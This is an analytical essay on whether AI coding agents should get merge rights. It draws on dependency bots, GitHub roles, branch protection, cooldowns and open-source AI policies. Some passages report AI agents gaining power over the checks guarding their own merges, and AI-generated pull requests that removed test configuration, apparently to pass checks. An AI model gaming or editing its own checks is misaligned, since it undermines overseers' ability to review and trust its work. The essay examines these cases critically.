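# Merge rights for AI coding agents and the precedent of dependency bots

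## What merging is, and who may do it

Software projects keep their code in a repository, a shared store that records every change and who made it. Programmers work on copies of the code. Their changes reach users only after a person or program merges them, which means adding them to the main code from which the project builds the software its users install. Most projects want a person to look at each change before merging it. Some make an exception for dependency bots, which are programs that propose newer versions of the outside packages a project uses (its dependencies). These projects merge the bots' routine updates as soon as automated tests pass. AI coding agents now submit changes of almost every kind, and some developers want to extend the exception to them.

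A merge right is permission to make a proposed change part of a project's main code. Whether an AI agent can earn one depends a good deal on what else comes with it, and the usual platforms attach quite a lot to it.

### One change, from proposal to users

Suppose a volunteer wants to correct a misleading error message in the compiler for Rust, a programming language that its community develops publicly on GitHub, the largest code-hosting site. The volunteer doesn't have permission to change the compiler, so they make their own copy of the repository (a fork), correct the message there and open a pull request. A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code that the project checks and reviews before accepting. GitHub's *About pull requests* explains that one page then collects the discussion, the line-by-line edits, the test results and a list of anything still blocking a merge.

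Next, according to Rust's *PR lifecycle*, software assigns a reviewer. Each time the volunteer updates the pull request, a testing service runs a small subset of the project's tests to catch common errors before a person spends time on them. The reviewer, who mostly works on the compiler in their free time, reads the change and may ask for more work. If the change might break other people's programs, the reviewer can ask for a "crater run", which uses the modified compiler to build all the packages in Rust's public registry.

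Once satisfied, the reviewer leaves a comment containing "r+", addressed to a bot called bors. This comment records approval of the change by an account other than the author's. Bors then places the change in a queue. When its turn comes, according to Rust's *Testing with CI*, bors combines it with the current main code and runs the full test suite on the result, sometimes bundling several small changes to save time. If everything passes, bors merges the change, and nobody at Rust merges by hand. The corrected message appears in the next "nightly" compiler, an early build for people who want the newest code, and maintainers can copy an important fix into the beta or stable versions through a separate pull request.

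In many projects, a merged change must also be released before it reaches users. Programmers' tools download a library from a public site called a package registry, so someone has to upload a new version there. Django, a widely used Python framework for building websites, gives that job to a small group called Releasers. A separate role, Merger, covers adding changes to the code.

### Five powers in one phrase

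People who talk of "merge rights" may mean any of five powers: proposing a change, approving it, carrying out the merge, changing the rules that guard the merge, and publishing a release. The platform encourages them to run these together. GitHub's *Repository roles for organizations* lists five standard roles (read, triage, write, maintain and admin) and the actions open to each. Sorted by power, the list comes out like this:

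| Power | What the holder can do | Lowest GitHub role that includes it |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing | Open a pull request from their own copy of the code | Read |
| Approving | Give an approval that counts towards the number a project requires | Write |
| Merging | Add the change to the main code, or tell the platform to do so once conditions hold | Write |
| Changing the rules | Decide how many approvals and which tests a merge needs, and who escapes them | Admin |
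| Publishing | Create a release or publish a package on GitHub | Write |

When a project gives an account the write role so that it can merge, the account can also approve other accounts' changes and create releases.

Branch protection is a set of platform rules that block a merge until it meets certain conditions. An administrator can require a certain number of approvals, passing tests, and approval of the latest version by someone other than the last person to edit the change. Administrators can also have earlier approvals cancelled if the change is later altered. GitHub's *About protected branches* notes that the rules do not bind administrators by default, though a project can choose to apply them to everyone. Administrators can also exempt others. When GitHub (2021) introduced exemptions from the pull request requirement for chosen people and teams, its example was an automated process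 that needed to change code without opening a pull request. Someone who can change the rules has to grant a bot this exemption, which does not let the bot change the rules itself.

Merging and rule-changing are less separate than the table makes them look, because an account that cannot change the rules may still be able to influence the test results they depend on. On GitHub, an account with the write role can edit the workflow files that run a project's tests. It can also report the result of any required test, unless an administrator has specified which app must report it, as GitHub recommends when the source matters.

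Package registries set publishing permissions separately from repository permissions. On PyPI, the main registry for Python packages, the Maintainer role allows a person to upload releases, and the Owner role allows a person to manage a project's collaborators. npm's *Staged publishing* describes how the main JavaScript registry can keep a new version in a holding area until a maintainer approves it using two-factor authentication. A setting described in GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) lets a project restrict an automated workflow to submitting versions to the holding area, so that a person must approve each release.

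Rust and Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, each use a bot that merges changes without taking any decision away from a person. Rust's bot, bors, only merges. People write the changes, and a member of the Rust team has to approve each one. Tide does the same job for Kubernetes. According to Kubernetes' *Pull Request Process*, it merges a change automatically once the tests pass and the necessary reviewers and code owners (people answerable for particular files) approve.

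Renovate, a dependency bot, opens and merges pull requests but does not approve them. If a project requires a review, Renovate's pull request has to wait for one. Its documentation gives GitHub users two ways around this requirement. An administrator can exempt Renovate from it, or the project can install a helper app that marks Renovate's auto-merging pull requests as approved. With the helper app, the record shows an approval from a second account even though no person has read the change.

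Both arrangements are auto-merge, meaning that software merges a change once set conditions hold, whether or not those conditions include human approval. Only Renovate's produces an unreviewed merge, one that no person examined and approved beforehand. The dispute over coding agents is about unreviewed merges, and treating the two terms as one causes much confusion. A project can automate every merge and still have a person review every change, or it can divide the powers among several programs with no human review at all. ZenBusiness' *Toss the Keys & Don't Watch the Catch* describes a company where Dependabot, GitHub's dependency bot, proposes updates and a separate tool built on a language model merges the routine ones overnight, passing the rest to people. Approval no longer has to come from a person either. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* describes an option,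 off by default, that lets administrators count approvals from its AI reviewer.

### How people acquire these powers

Projects seldom let a newcomer do more than propose changes. They set up trust tiers, which are levels of permission that go up to publishing releases, and people move up as others come to rely on them. Names vary, but the usual order is outside contributor, triager, committer, maintainer, publisher.

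Outside contributors can propose changes to a project. For example, anyone may open a pull request at Node.js, a system for running JavaScript outside the browser. On GitHub, outsiders can also review other people's changes, though their reviews do not count towards the approvals a project requires.

A triager labels reports and pull requests, closes duplicates, and asks the right people for reviews, but has no permission to change code. GitHub's *Delegate responsibilities with expanded repository permissions* (2019) announced the triage and maintain roles. Before then, a project that wanted to give a helper more than read access also had to let them change the source code.

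Committers approve and merge. Node.js calls them collaborators and normally requires two of them to approve a change, or one if the pull request has been open for more than seven days. Django's Mergers may merge minor changes from other people, but a Merger who is the main author of a change needs approval from another Merger or from a member of the steering council, the security team or the team that handles triage and review. Promotion at Django thus brings the power to judge other people's work and no exemption from having one's own judged. In that respect an agent with permission for unreviewed merges would hold something that Django withholds from its most trusted programmers. (A project with a single maintainer is another matter, since there is nobody to ask.)

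A maintainer is responsible for the project, decides what enters the code and often decides what is released. GitHub's maintain role is narrower. It adds control over settings such as how pull requests merge, but leaves the protection rules to administrators. In a small project the maintainer is usually the administrator too. The publisher holds the registry account. This is the top tier because a release reaches users directly, but the publisher need not be the most senior person. At Django, one person may be both Merger and Releaser.

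Contributors gain more trusted roles partly through their track record, which is the history of their changes and how those turned out. Others use it as evidence about future changes, but it is rarely enough alone. The Kubernetes documentation team requires at least five substantial pull requests before someone can apply for membership, an early role, and the applicant also needs two reviewers or approvers as sponsors. At Django, the steering council votes on each Merger and Releaser and can vote to remove them. Mergers may not sit on the council, so the people who grant the permission to merge are not the ones who use it.

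### The argument for letting agents merge

A dependency bot responds to a fixed trigger, such as a new version or a security alert, by proposing a different version of a package. *AIDev* (2026), a study of coding agents' pull requests, attributes this kind of narrow, rule-bound work to older automation. A coding agent is an AI system that takes on a task, writes the changes it judges necessary, and revises them over many steps with little supervision. Microsoft's *Responsible use of GitHub Copilot coding agent on GitHub.com* and GitHub's *Dependabot alerts are now assignable to AI agents for remediation* (2026) both describe agents that work this way.

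Developers who want agents to merge tend to compare them to new colleagues. In an essay on agent autonomy, ashtom argues that teams expect new colleagues to earn trust before they get autonomy, and that AI should follow the same path. In the first of the essay's four stages, an agent only makes suggestions. By the second, it might auto-merge formatting fixes and "safe refactors", which are rewrites meant to leave a program's behaviour unchanged. The essay *All checks have passed* is more cautious, noting that tests pass just as easily when they test the wrong thing, but it also expects auto-merge to become accepted for low-risk changes with clear criteria and a track record.

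At least one AI agent already merges some of its own changes in the repository where it works. *Earning Merge Authority* (Bob, 2026) is the agent's own account of how this came about. Half of its sessions were ending with every task waiting for human review. On March 6, 2026, it asked its creator for permission to merge three kinds of pull request by itself: documentation, tests, and fixes to the automated checks. The creator replied only "Continue." A script now confirms, among other things, that the tests pass, that a separate AI has reviewed the change, and that the change touches only permitted files. The agent may not merge changes to its operating instructions by itself, and every merge is logged.

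In support, Bob cites more than 1,700 sessions and a 98.6% acceptance rate for its pull requests. Over ten sessions, the share that were blocked fell from 50% to 20%, with no bad merges, but the agent runs eight to twelve sessions a day, so this covers only about one day. The third category also includes the files that configure the repository's checks, so the agent gained a little power to change the checks on merges as well as the power to merge.

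Dependency bots give the advocates a closer precedent than junior colleagues do, because they are software that already merges changes without review in projects people depend on. With that precedent included, the advocates' case has five premises.

1. Dependency bots gained merge rights through a good record. Projects watched the bots' updates go in safely for long enough, and then stopped examining each one.
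2. A good record is sound evidence about later changes. If nearly all of a contributor's past pull requests were fine, the next one probably will be.
3. Agents are enough like bots to take the same route. Both are programs, and both send their proposals through the same tests and the same branch protection.
4. Scope limits and attestations can contain the remaining risk. A scope limit is a rule confining a permission to certain files, kinds of change or sizes of change, like the three categories in Bob's request. An attestation is a signed, checkable statement about who or what performed a step in making software.
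5. The human review given up adds too little to justify its cost. Bob makes this claim about documentation, tests and check fixes, where it says a person adds minimal value over the automated tests. ZenBusiness says something similar of the Monday-morning pile of updates, in which nobody reads the seventeenth as carefully as the first.

A project that accepts all five has reason to let an agent with a good enough record merge some of its own changes unreviewed.

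## What dependency bots were allowed to do

The first well-known dependency bot had a poor record, and GitHub removed auto-merge from Dependabot when the bot was already successful. Both facts count against the advocates' first premise, that dependency bots earned their merge rights through a good record, though it may well be true of some projects.

### Greenkeeper's unmerged pull requests

Greenkeeper was one of the first dependency bots. Its team had worked on automated updates since 2015, according to *Snyk partners with the makers of Greenkeeper* (Berman and Mckean, 2020). When an npm package had a new version, Greenkeeper opened a pull request that changed the version number in a project's dependency list. Any tests the project had then ran, and a person decided whether to merge.

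Pull requests from the dependency bot Greenkeeper mostly went unmerged. *Can Automated Pull Requests Encourage Software Developers to Upgrade Out-of-Date Dependencies?* (Mirhosseini and Parnin, 2017) compared 7,470 JavaScript projects. Of these, 2,578 received Greenkeeper's pull requests, 3,619 displayed a badge that turned red when their dependencies fell out of date, and 1,273 used neither. The Greenkeeper projects upgraded their dependencies 1.6 times as often as the projects with no tool, but they merged only 32% of the pull requests on which automated tests had run and about 27% of the rest. For ordinary pull requests, the paper cites an earlier figure of 80% merged within three days.

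A low merge rate can have harmless causes. Some package authors published several versions within minutes, so a project could receive a pull request for each when it needed only the last. But tests also failed on 24% of Greenkeeper's pull requests, and some projects that merged an update went back to the old version two or three days later. Overall, the Greenkeeper projects made about one downgrade for every six upgrades.

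Greenkeeper caused little of this. The bot could edit the version number correctly and still break the project, because the new version of the package could itself cause problems. After an updated library introduced some nasty bugs, one developer asked, "If everything is working now, why would I touch it?" Mirhosseini and Parnin suggested that bots should show a confidence score for each update, based, for example, on how often other projects had rolled it back. Greenkeeper's makers, Neighbourhoodie (2020), closed the service in June 2020 and offered to move its users to one run by the security company Snyk.

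### Dependabot loses its auto-merge

By then Greenkeeper had two strong competitors: Renovate, first released in January 2017, and Dependabot, which followed in May. GitHub bought Dependabot in 2019 and rebuilt it as part of the platform. The original version, renamed Dependabot Preview, had an auto-merge option. In April 2021, GitHub announced in *Goodbye Dependabot Preview, hello Dependabot!* that Preview would shut down that August and that its replacement would not support auto-merge "for the foreseeable future".

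Projects had merged more than seven million of Preview's pull requests, so the bot had a track record. GitHub's stated reason for deciding against auto-merge concerned the packages: "We always recommend verifying your dependencies before merging them". *Dependabot and security pull requests* (Rebatchi, Bissyandé and Moha, 2024) describes the debate behind the decision. Auto-merge could help malicious packages spread, and some developers thought they should keep control of every merge into their projects.

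GitHub still allowed automatic merging. For projects that had vetted their dependencies, or used only internal ones, the same announcement recommended third-party auto-merge apps or GitHub Actions, the platform's system for running automated tasks. In January 2026, GitHub retired the comment commands that told Dependabot to merge a pull request, and directed users to the platform's ordinary merge controls. Dependabot now only proposes updates, and projects that want them merged automatically must set that up themselves.

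*Automating Dependency Updates in Practice* (He, He and colleagues, 2022) examined 1,823 active GitHub projects that each had at least ten stars and had merged at least ten Dependabot pull requests. The new Dependabot had opened 540,665 pull requests in these projects before mid-February 2022. Of these, 502,752 were routine updates and the rest fixed known security flaws. The projects merged about 70% of the routine updates, half of those within about four hours. Third-party auto-merge tools merged 8.17% of the pull requests, or roughly one merge in nine.

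The samples behind Greenkeeper's 32% and Dependabot's 70% differ too much for the rise to show that bots earned trust. Mirhosseini and Parnin included projects that had received as few as one Greenkeeper pull request, while He and colleagues excluded any project that had merged fewer than ten Dependabot pull requests.

The 8.17% figure counts auto-merges, some of which a person may have approved first. But a person who clicks the merge button may not have read anything. One developer told He and colleagues that auto-merge "basically already happens when I merge such PRs". Another, who merged about 60 updates a day, could not tell whether attackers had published some of them, and wanted an authority where people check new versions. Unreviewed merges may therefore have been much more common than the figure suggests.

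*An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular repositories between July 2025 and April 2026. About 14% had switched on GitHub's own auto-merge for at least one Dependabot pull request. That is a minimum for automated merging, since it leaves out third-party apps and projects' own workflows.

Of the 84 developers whose survey answers He and colleagues sorted into common requests, 19 asked for auto-merge. Three of the 27 projects that explained why they had abandoned Dependabot cited the lack of auto-merge as a reason.

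### Setting up auto-merge for one kind of update

Version numbers let a project single out a kind of update. Under a convention called semantic versioning, a move from 2.3.4 to 2.3.5 is a patch, which should only fix faults. A move to 2.4.0 is a minor update, which may add features, and a move to 3.0.0 is a major one, which may break programs that worked before. With Dependabot on GitHub, the setup goes roughly like this:

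1. An administrator allows auto-merge in the repository's settings and uses branch protection to require certain tests.
2. Someone adds a workflow, a file of automated steps, that runs when Dependabot opens a pull request. The workflow has to confirm that the pull request really is Dependabot's, since attackers have forged the bot's identity.
3. The workflow reads which package the update concerns and whether the update is major, minor or patch.
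4. If the update fits the project's rule, the workflow tells GitHub to merge it once the required conditions hold. An example in the documentation from GitHub covers patch updates to one named package.
5. If the project requires an approval, a person can give it. The documentation also shows a step in which the workflow approves the pull request.
6. GitHub merges the update when the tests pass. If they fail, the pull request stays open for a person to deal with.

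A project can allow automatic merging for far more than one package. Nais, the application platform of Norway's labour and welfare agency, publishes a workflow that auto-merges all minor and patch updates. It also merges major updates to GitHub Actions components, which are ready-made parts for building workflows. According to its instructions, users should also turn on branch protection, since otherwise the workflow "might not work as expected".

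Renovate has an auto-merge setting, which its documentation recommends for any update that a person would merge anyway. The documentation suggests starting with lock files, which list the exact package versions a project installs. Refreshing a lock file brings in newer versions within the range the project already accepts. Other examples are updates to linters (tools that check code for style and common mistakes) and all minor and patch updates, except to packages numbered below 1.0.0, whose updates may break things at any time. By default, Renovate waits for tests to pass before merging, but a project without tests can turn off this requirement.

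Renovate can even merge an update without a pull request. In this mode, it tests the update on a separate copy of the code, adds it to the main code if the tests pass, and opens a pull request only if they fail. Nobody is notified of a successful update, which is recorded only in the project's history.

All these rules rely on a package's publisher, someone outside the project, to decide whether a release counts as a patch, and publishers get this wrong. Tanaka and colleagues cite two studies of Java packages that found breaking changes in minor and patch releases. A malicious release can also carry a patch number.

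### Learning from other projects' tests

A project's own tests may miss a fault in a new version, so both bots also draw on what happened in other projects. Dependabot does this with its compatibility score. Rombaut, Cogo and Hassan (2024), in *Leveraging the Crowd for Dependency Management*, give the formula:

compatibility score = successful updates ÷ candidate updates

Dependabot scores a version change by the share of pull requests proposing it in which the project's tests still pass with the new version. It counts only projects whose tests were passing beforehand. For example, if Dependabot proposes moving a package from 2.3.4 to 2.3.5 in 40 such projects and the tests still pass in 38, the score is 38 ÷ 40, or 95%. Dependabot displays this score on every pull request that proposes the same move.

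The score needs at least five candidate updates, and Dependabot counts each pair of old and new versions separately. If only four projects have updated from 2.3.3 to 2.3.5, the score for that update is "unknown", even if 40 others have already tested 2.3.5 after updating from a different version. Among 618,045 version pairs with at least one candidate update, Rombaut and colleagues found that 83% had fewer than five. If Dependabot had pooled the results for each new version, regardless of the old one, only 22% would have had fewer than five.

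He and colleagues found a known score on just 3.4% of the pull requests they examined. A shortage of test results cannot fully explain this, because some updates with plenty of results also had no score. When He and colleagues asked why, Dependabot's maintainers said the information was confidential.

Most developers did not need the score to merge a pull request. In He and colleagues' data, projects merged 70% of pull requests with an unknown score and 80% of those with a perfect score. A low score did seem to deter developers, since projects merged only 30% of pull requests scoring below 80%.

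A high score can also mislead. Rombaut and colleagues imagine a developer, Alice, who has written no tests for the parts of her program that use outside packages. She sees a score of 100%, merges the update, and finds a few days later that it has broken something. The score was based on five candidate updates, including her own pull request, which her inadequate tests had let pass. Real projects have similar gaps. Rombaut and colleagues classed 11% of the automated checks that ran on Dependabot's pull requests as useless for judging compatibility. Some of these checks, for example, only attach a label.

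Renovate's *Merge Confidence* describes a broader measure, which combines the age of a release, the share of the package's Renovate users who have adopted it, and the percentage of updates that passed tests. It rates each update as low, neutral, high or very high. An update gets the top rating only if the release is months old and has either high adoption or very high test results. An npm release must be at least three days old to be rated even "high", because npm lets authors withdraw it before then. Paying customers and some open-source projects can tell Renovate to auto-merge only updates rated very high, but they cannot fully check the ratings because the company keeps the algorithm private.

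Both measures estimate whether an update will break something. Tests seldom reveal malicious code because the package can otherwise work normally, so a compromised release might score very well. The age requirement in Merge Confidence helps more here because it gives other people time to find the problem.

### Waiting before an update

Some projects make that wait a separate rule, called a cooldown. Suppose a new version of a package comes out on Monday. With a three-day cooldown, the bot does not propose it until Thursday. If the registry finds malicious code and removes the version on Tuesday, the project never receives a pull request for it.

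Renovate introduced a waiting period in 2019 because projects that updated immediately could break if npm authors then withdrew the release. Dependabot added an optional cooldown in July 2025 to defend against supply-chain attacks, which reach their victims through software they already trust. In July 2026 GitHub made a three-day cooldown the default for every project that uses Dependabot's routine updates (GitHub, *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown*). Updates that fix known security flaws still arrive immediately, and a project can change the cooldown or turn it off.

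The argument for waiting is that people usually catch malicious releases of popular packages quickly. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* describes a September 2025 attack on chalk, debug and about a dozen other npm packages, which together had more than two billion weekly downloads. The malicious versions were available for about two hours. GitHub also cites a review of 21 widely reported incidents between 2018 and 2026, and concludes that a cooldown could have filtered out most of the short-lived malicious releases before anyone installed them. This is decent evidence for waiting a few days, but weaker evidence about how many attacks a cooldown would stop overall, because a review of reported incidents can't include attacks that nobody has noticed.

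Few projects had chosen to use a Dependabot cooldown before it became the default. Of the 1,462 repositories that Tanaka and colleagues studied, 135 (about 9%) adopted one in the first ten months. The monthly increases were largest in March and April 2026, and an attack on the popular package axios at the end of March may have prompted some of the later adoptions. None of the 135 dropped cooldowns entirely. Most set a single delay for all updates, usually seven days, but the study does not show that either three or seven days is best.

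Tanaka and colleagues could find a motive for 92 of the adoptions, and security was a factor in 83 of those. In 43 cases the project was responding to a warning from a security linter, so another automated tool often prompted the adoption.

One objection to waiting is that it delays fixes. Security updates are exempt, but only if the flaw has been publicly identified, so Dependabot holds back a release that fixes an unannounced flaw as if it were routine. Still, Rebatchi and colleagues found that flaws in dependencies stayed hidden for 512 days on average, and three more days add little to that. Projects can also exempt particular packages where speed matters more, as a few early adopters did for reasons that included getting fixes to cryptographic libraries quickly.

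The other objection is that cooldowns rely on other people to install or inspect a new version first and find the malware. If everyone waited, there would be no early users to report a bad release. GitHub's case rests partly on security researchers and automated scanners, which can examine a release without using it in a real project. That is a reasonable answer for malware that a scanner can recognise, but it works less well for ordinary faults that only appear in use, and hardly at all for code that an attacker has designed to lie dormant. GitHub concedes that a cooldown does little against dormant backdoors, sabotage by a package's own maintainer or a compromised build system, and it still recommends reviewing updates before merging them.

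### Permission for a kind of change

Some evidence supports the first premise. Rombaut and colleagues built statistical models to predict whether a project would merge a Dependabot update that had too few test results for a score. The most useful information tended to be the project's own history, such as how many of Dependabot's pull requests it had merged before. Good experiences may have made people more willing to accept the next update, but the same pattern would appear if some projects merged nearly everything from the start and others merged very little. The models can't distinguish between these explanations.

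A typical project rule allows patch updates to a certain package to be merged if the tests pass. It names the bot so that the workflow can identify which pull requests to handle, but it sets no condition based on how the bot's earlier updates turned out. The compatibility score and Merge Confidence describe a particular release of a particular package, not the bot's past performance.

Individual projects allowed only a narrow kind of change to merge without review, and other systems that do this have similar limits. Premise 1 is wrong about what the permission was for, even if good experience encouraged some projects to grant it. It is also wrong about GitHub, which became more cautious as Dependabot's record grew. The three-day wait applies by default, even in projects that have merged Dependabot's updates without trouble for years.

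## How open-source projects treat coding agents now

Most coding agents have less permission to merge than dependency bots, which can merge narrow kinds of change. Anyone can usually open a pull request, but most projects with a written AI policy want a person to read an agent's work and take responsibility for it before proposing it. Agents that maintainers run themselves have the most freedom, but a person usually still merges their changes.

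### What the written policies allow

*AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) found rules about AI in the contribution guidelines of only 118 of 1,000 popular GitHub repositories. Of these, 92 allowed contributors to use AI and 26 discouraged or banned it. Sixty required contributors to disclose AI use, and 88 (about three quarters) required a "human in the loop", meaning a person who reviews and understands the AI's output and takes responsibility for it.

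Some projects ban AI-generated contributions outright, so agents can't even propose changes, and people can't submit work they made with AI. PostgREST, which turns a database into a web service, forbids any content made with AI assistance. Aseprite, a program for drawing pixel art, refuses to merge code that an AI wrote or co-wrote. Such bans are fairly rare among big projects. *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* (Chiang, 2026) cites a site that tracks the policies of 221 popular or widely used projects, of which 24 banned AI-generated contributions in November 2026.

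Projects that discourage AI give different reasons. Immich, a photo library, finds that AI-generated code takes too much back-and-forth to fix. Mastodon, a social network, wants to protect "genuine human interaction" in its work. A ban also spares maintainers from judging how well each contributor understood the code. But it depends on contributors being honest, because finished code often doesn't show who or what wrote it.

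Ghostty, a terminal program, allows AI under strict conditions. Contributors must name the tool they used, say how much it did, and be able to explain the change without an AI's help. In the pull request that tightened the policy, mitchellh (2026) writes that many of Ghostty's maintainers use AI every day and that "This is not an anti-AI stance." The power to propose a change therefore belongs to the person, even when an agent wrote the code.

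LLVM, a collection of tools for building compilers, spells out in more detail what an agent may not do. Contributors must read all AI-generated code before they ask anyone else to, and must label changes that contain a lot of it. The policy bans agents that act in the project's online spaces without human approval, and gives as an example the Claude agent that people can summon on GitHub. Under this ban, an agent can't propose or merge changes on its own, or post review comments or approvals that no person has checked. The ban was still in LLVM's documentation in August 2026.

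LLVM's policy on coding agents follows its "golden rule" that the benefit of a change has to outweigh the time maintainers spend reviewing it. Maintainers used to look at nearly every change, because anyone who bothered to write one might become a regular contributor. Agent output that the submitter hasn't read takes just as long to review, but it is much weaker evidence that the submitter is interested in the project. LLVM also forbids the use of AI on problems it sets aside for beginners, because those exist to teach people the code.

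LLVM took some of its wording from a proposal at Fedora, a version of Linux. Fedora's rules let reviewers use AI to help them but not to decide whether to accept a change, according to a guide from Scientific Python, a community of scientific software projects.

Hora and Robbes found that several of these policies require disclosure only when AI use is "significant" or "meaningful", without defining either word. Maintainers also have no reliable way to check that the human in the loop read anything. Requiring one does give them someone to question during review and hold responsible afterwards.

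### The Linux kernel drops its credit line

In version 7.1, the Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* asked contributors to add an "Assisted-by" line naming the AI tool and exact model, so that the project's permanent history would record AI help. Only people may add a "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies that they have the right to submit the code. The human submitter must also review everything the AI wrote and take full responsibility for it.

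Kernel maintainers add their own sign-offs when they accept a change and pass it on, so an agent that cannot sign off can neither submit nor accept a change in the normal way. Under the kernel's procedure for bugs, an AI assistant still finds the fault, tries to reproduce it, writes and tests a fix, and drafts the explanation. It then leaves the result to a person, because the assistant "must never send anything itself".

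The Linux kernel has kept its rule on sign-offs but dropped the credit line. In July 2026, the kernel developer Christian Brauner proposed replacing the model's name with the general term "LLM" (large language model), arguing that the name was free advertising and not very informative. Corbet (2026) put the change forward for discussion in *coding-assistants* and mentioned that at least one maintainer was already deleting the lines. By September, the kernel's rules used "LLM". In October, according to a news report quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), maintainers agreed to drop the requirement. They still want contributors to explain how a change was made, but in the cover letter, the message that introduces a set of changes, rather than in the change's permanent description. By November, the kernel's page no longer mentioned the credit line.

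Reviewers who read the cover letter lose no information this way, but anyone who later wants to know how AI-assisted changes turned out can no longer search the kernel's history for them. LPAR raises the same problem for tracing defects. Even the shorter credit line would not have let anyone separate the results by model.

Other projects also collect disclosures mainly to help reviewers. LLVM says its labels are not meant to track which parts of the code are AI-generated. Kubernetes, according to Scientific Python, forbids AI credit lines and wants disclosure in the pull request instead. This makes it harder for agents to earn merge rights through a track record, because someone has to know which changes the agents made.

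*A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (2026) examined 5,682 repositories behind the packages that other software depends on most. The share of changes declaring AI involvement rose from 0.48% in August 2025 to 5.32% in July 2026. The true share of changes involving AI is probably higher, because the count excludes undisclosed use.

### GitHub's default for its own agent

GitHub places its own coding agent, Copilot, in the lowest trust tier. According to GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*, when Copilot opens a pull request or adds to one, the platform treats it like an outside contributor. The project's automated workflows, which usually include its tests, do not run until a person clicks a button to allow them.

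By default, GitHub doesn't run workflows on Copilot's pull requests until someone clicks to start them, because the workflows may have access to passwords, access tokens or permissions in the repository. This means Copilot gets no test results until someone notices the pull request. To avoid that delay, GitHub added a setting in March 2026 that lets a repository's administrators skip this step, so that the workflows start at once.

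The setting relaxes a check on running tests but does not let Copilot approve or merge pull requests. It still involves some trust because, depending on how a project has configured its workflows, code that no person has read may run with access to the project's secrets and could do harm even if a maintainer later rejects the pull request.

### Slop, and what maintainers do about it

Maintainers are cautious largely because of "AI slop", their name for low-quality contributions that people generate with AI in large numbers. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) searched 10,000 popular, established repositories for pull requests with "slop" or a similar term in the title or label, and found 1,786 in 76 repositories after removing false matches.

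The monthly number of pull requests made with AI was very small until October 2025, when it reached 50. It was 62 in January 2026, peaked at 342 in May, and stayed above 320 in June and July. Contributors disclosed AI use from the start in only 14% of cases, and in another 1.6% after a maintainer asked. Maintainers merged 11 of the pull requests. Half of those they rejected were closed within about six hours.

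The total is a minimum, since most projects don't label slop in a searchable way. Part of the growth may come from wider use of the word "slop". Two repositories, the AI library transformers and the Python package click, supplied about 42% of the cases. The 0.6% merge rate is a poor guide to AI-assisted changes in general, because maintainers had already identified the changes in this sample as bad.

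Where maintainers gave a reason for rejecting a pull request, Raskin and colleagues found that the most common was a breach of the project's AI policy (141 cases), followed by changes that made no sense to the maintainer (122). In 117 cases the only reason was that the pull request looked AI-generated, which is a weak basis for enforcing a ban. Maintainers suspected malicious code in only three cases. But one pull request to transformers edited a workflow, and one to the monitoring tool uptime-kuma removed the configuration for its automated tests, apparently to make the checks pass. An agent that did this with permission to merge would in effect be changing the rules its own pull request had to meet.

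Apache DataFusion, a system for querying data, had about 300 open pull requests in the summer of 2026 and 500 by mid-October, according to Lamb (2026) in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*. One account opened 12 in under three hours. On some days, tests took more than seven hours to start. Lamb, who helps maintain the project, used to feel that anyone who had made the effort to write a change deserved a proper review, but found this impossible to keep up once a short prompt could produce a change.

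DataFusion responded by limiting outsiders to three open pull requests each and making them run tests on their own GitHub allowance. It asks agents not to open pull requests without meaningful human oversight, and closes those that lack it. Lamb has also begun asking for more changes to already approved pull requests, because some maintainers seem to approve whatever a coding agent has approved. One pull request shrank from more than 1,200 lines to 191 after Lamb asked for changes.

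GitHub has made limits like these easier to impose. In February 2026, GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* described controls that let a project accept pull requests only from collaborators, or from nobody. Chiang reports that in June GitHub let projects cap the number of pull requests an outsider can have open, and in October it let them exempt accounts that are old enough or have already had a certain number of changes merged. Under this exemption, a track record earns a contributor only permission to propose more changes at once.

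These limits protect maintainers' time but do not show which contributors are trustworthy. Chiang argues that projects should not mistake them for a security measure, because malicious code has tended to come from people or accounts the project already trusted. Projects with good enough tests may not need the limits. Chiang reports that pull requests have not been a problem for curl, a data transfer tool, because nobody has to look at one until it has passed all 200 automated checks.

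### A maintainer who welcomes AI contributions

Miguel de Icaza, who maintains SwiftTerm, a library for building terminal programs, has had a much better experience. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (de Icaza, 2026), he estimates that 80% of incoming pull requests involve AI. Early AI fixes tended to patch a symptom and miss the underlying fault. Over the past year they have mostly been "in the right ballpark", and users who would once have sent only a bug report now also send a possible solution.

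De Icaza runs two AI review tools on a contributor's code before reading it closely. The tools find design flaws that would take hours to trace by hand, and if the contributor disappears, de Icaza can finish the fix alone. The maintainer still decides whether to merge. De Icaza thinks projects should ask whether contributors understand and have tested their changes, not how they wrote them.

Strict rules about the origin of code can penalize contributors who follow them. De Icaza offered a small, tested fix to Godot, a game engine, and disclosed the use of AI. Godot rejected the fix under its policy. It was one of 60 to 80 improvements that de Icaza's team had made to its own copy of Godot, and such work now tends to stay there. A contributor who hadn't disclosed the use of AI might have got the same fix accepted. The low disclosure rate in the slop study is consistent with this, but it could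 equally reflect contributors who never read the rules.

Both maintainers may be right about their own projects. SwiftTerm's contributors are mostly users who need a problem solved, while many of DataFusion's seem to have no connection with the software. Project size also matters. A Linux Foundation survey found that slop hits large projects hardest (reported in Zorz, 2026, *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*). De Icaza accepts that a project as big as Godot has to protect its volunteer reviewers.

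### Projects that run their own agents

Some projects now refuse outsiders' code and have their own agents write it. The drawing tool tldraw began automatically closing outside pull requests in January 2026. Telerik reports that tldraw's creator, Steve Ruiz, regarded each open pull request as a promise to review it with care, and that many of the AI-generated ones were based on a misunderstanding of the code. Ruiz's own use of AI caused part of the problem. According to RedMonk, he had used AI to write descriptions of work to be done, some of them poor, and contributors gave these to their own AI tools, which produced pull requests based on the errors in the descriptions.

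Flue, a framework for building agents, automatically turns each outside pull request into a bug report or a discussion (MacManus, 2026, *PRs NOT Welcome*). Its maintainers prefer to have their own agents do the coding. This reverses the usual order of the trust tiers by allowing the maintainers' agents, but not experienced outside programmers, to propose changes.

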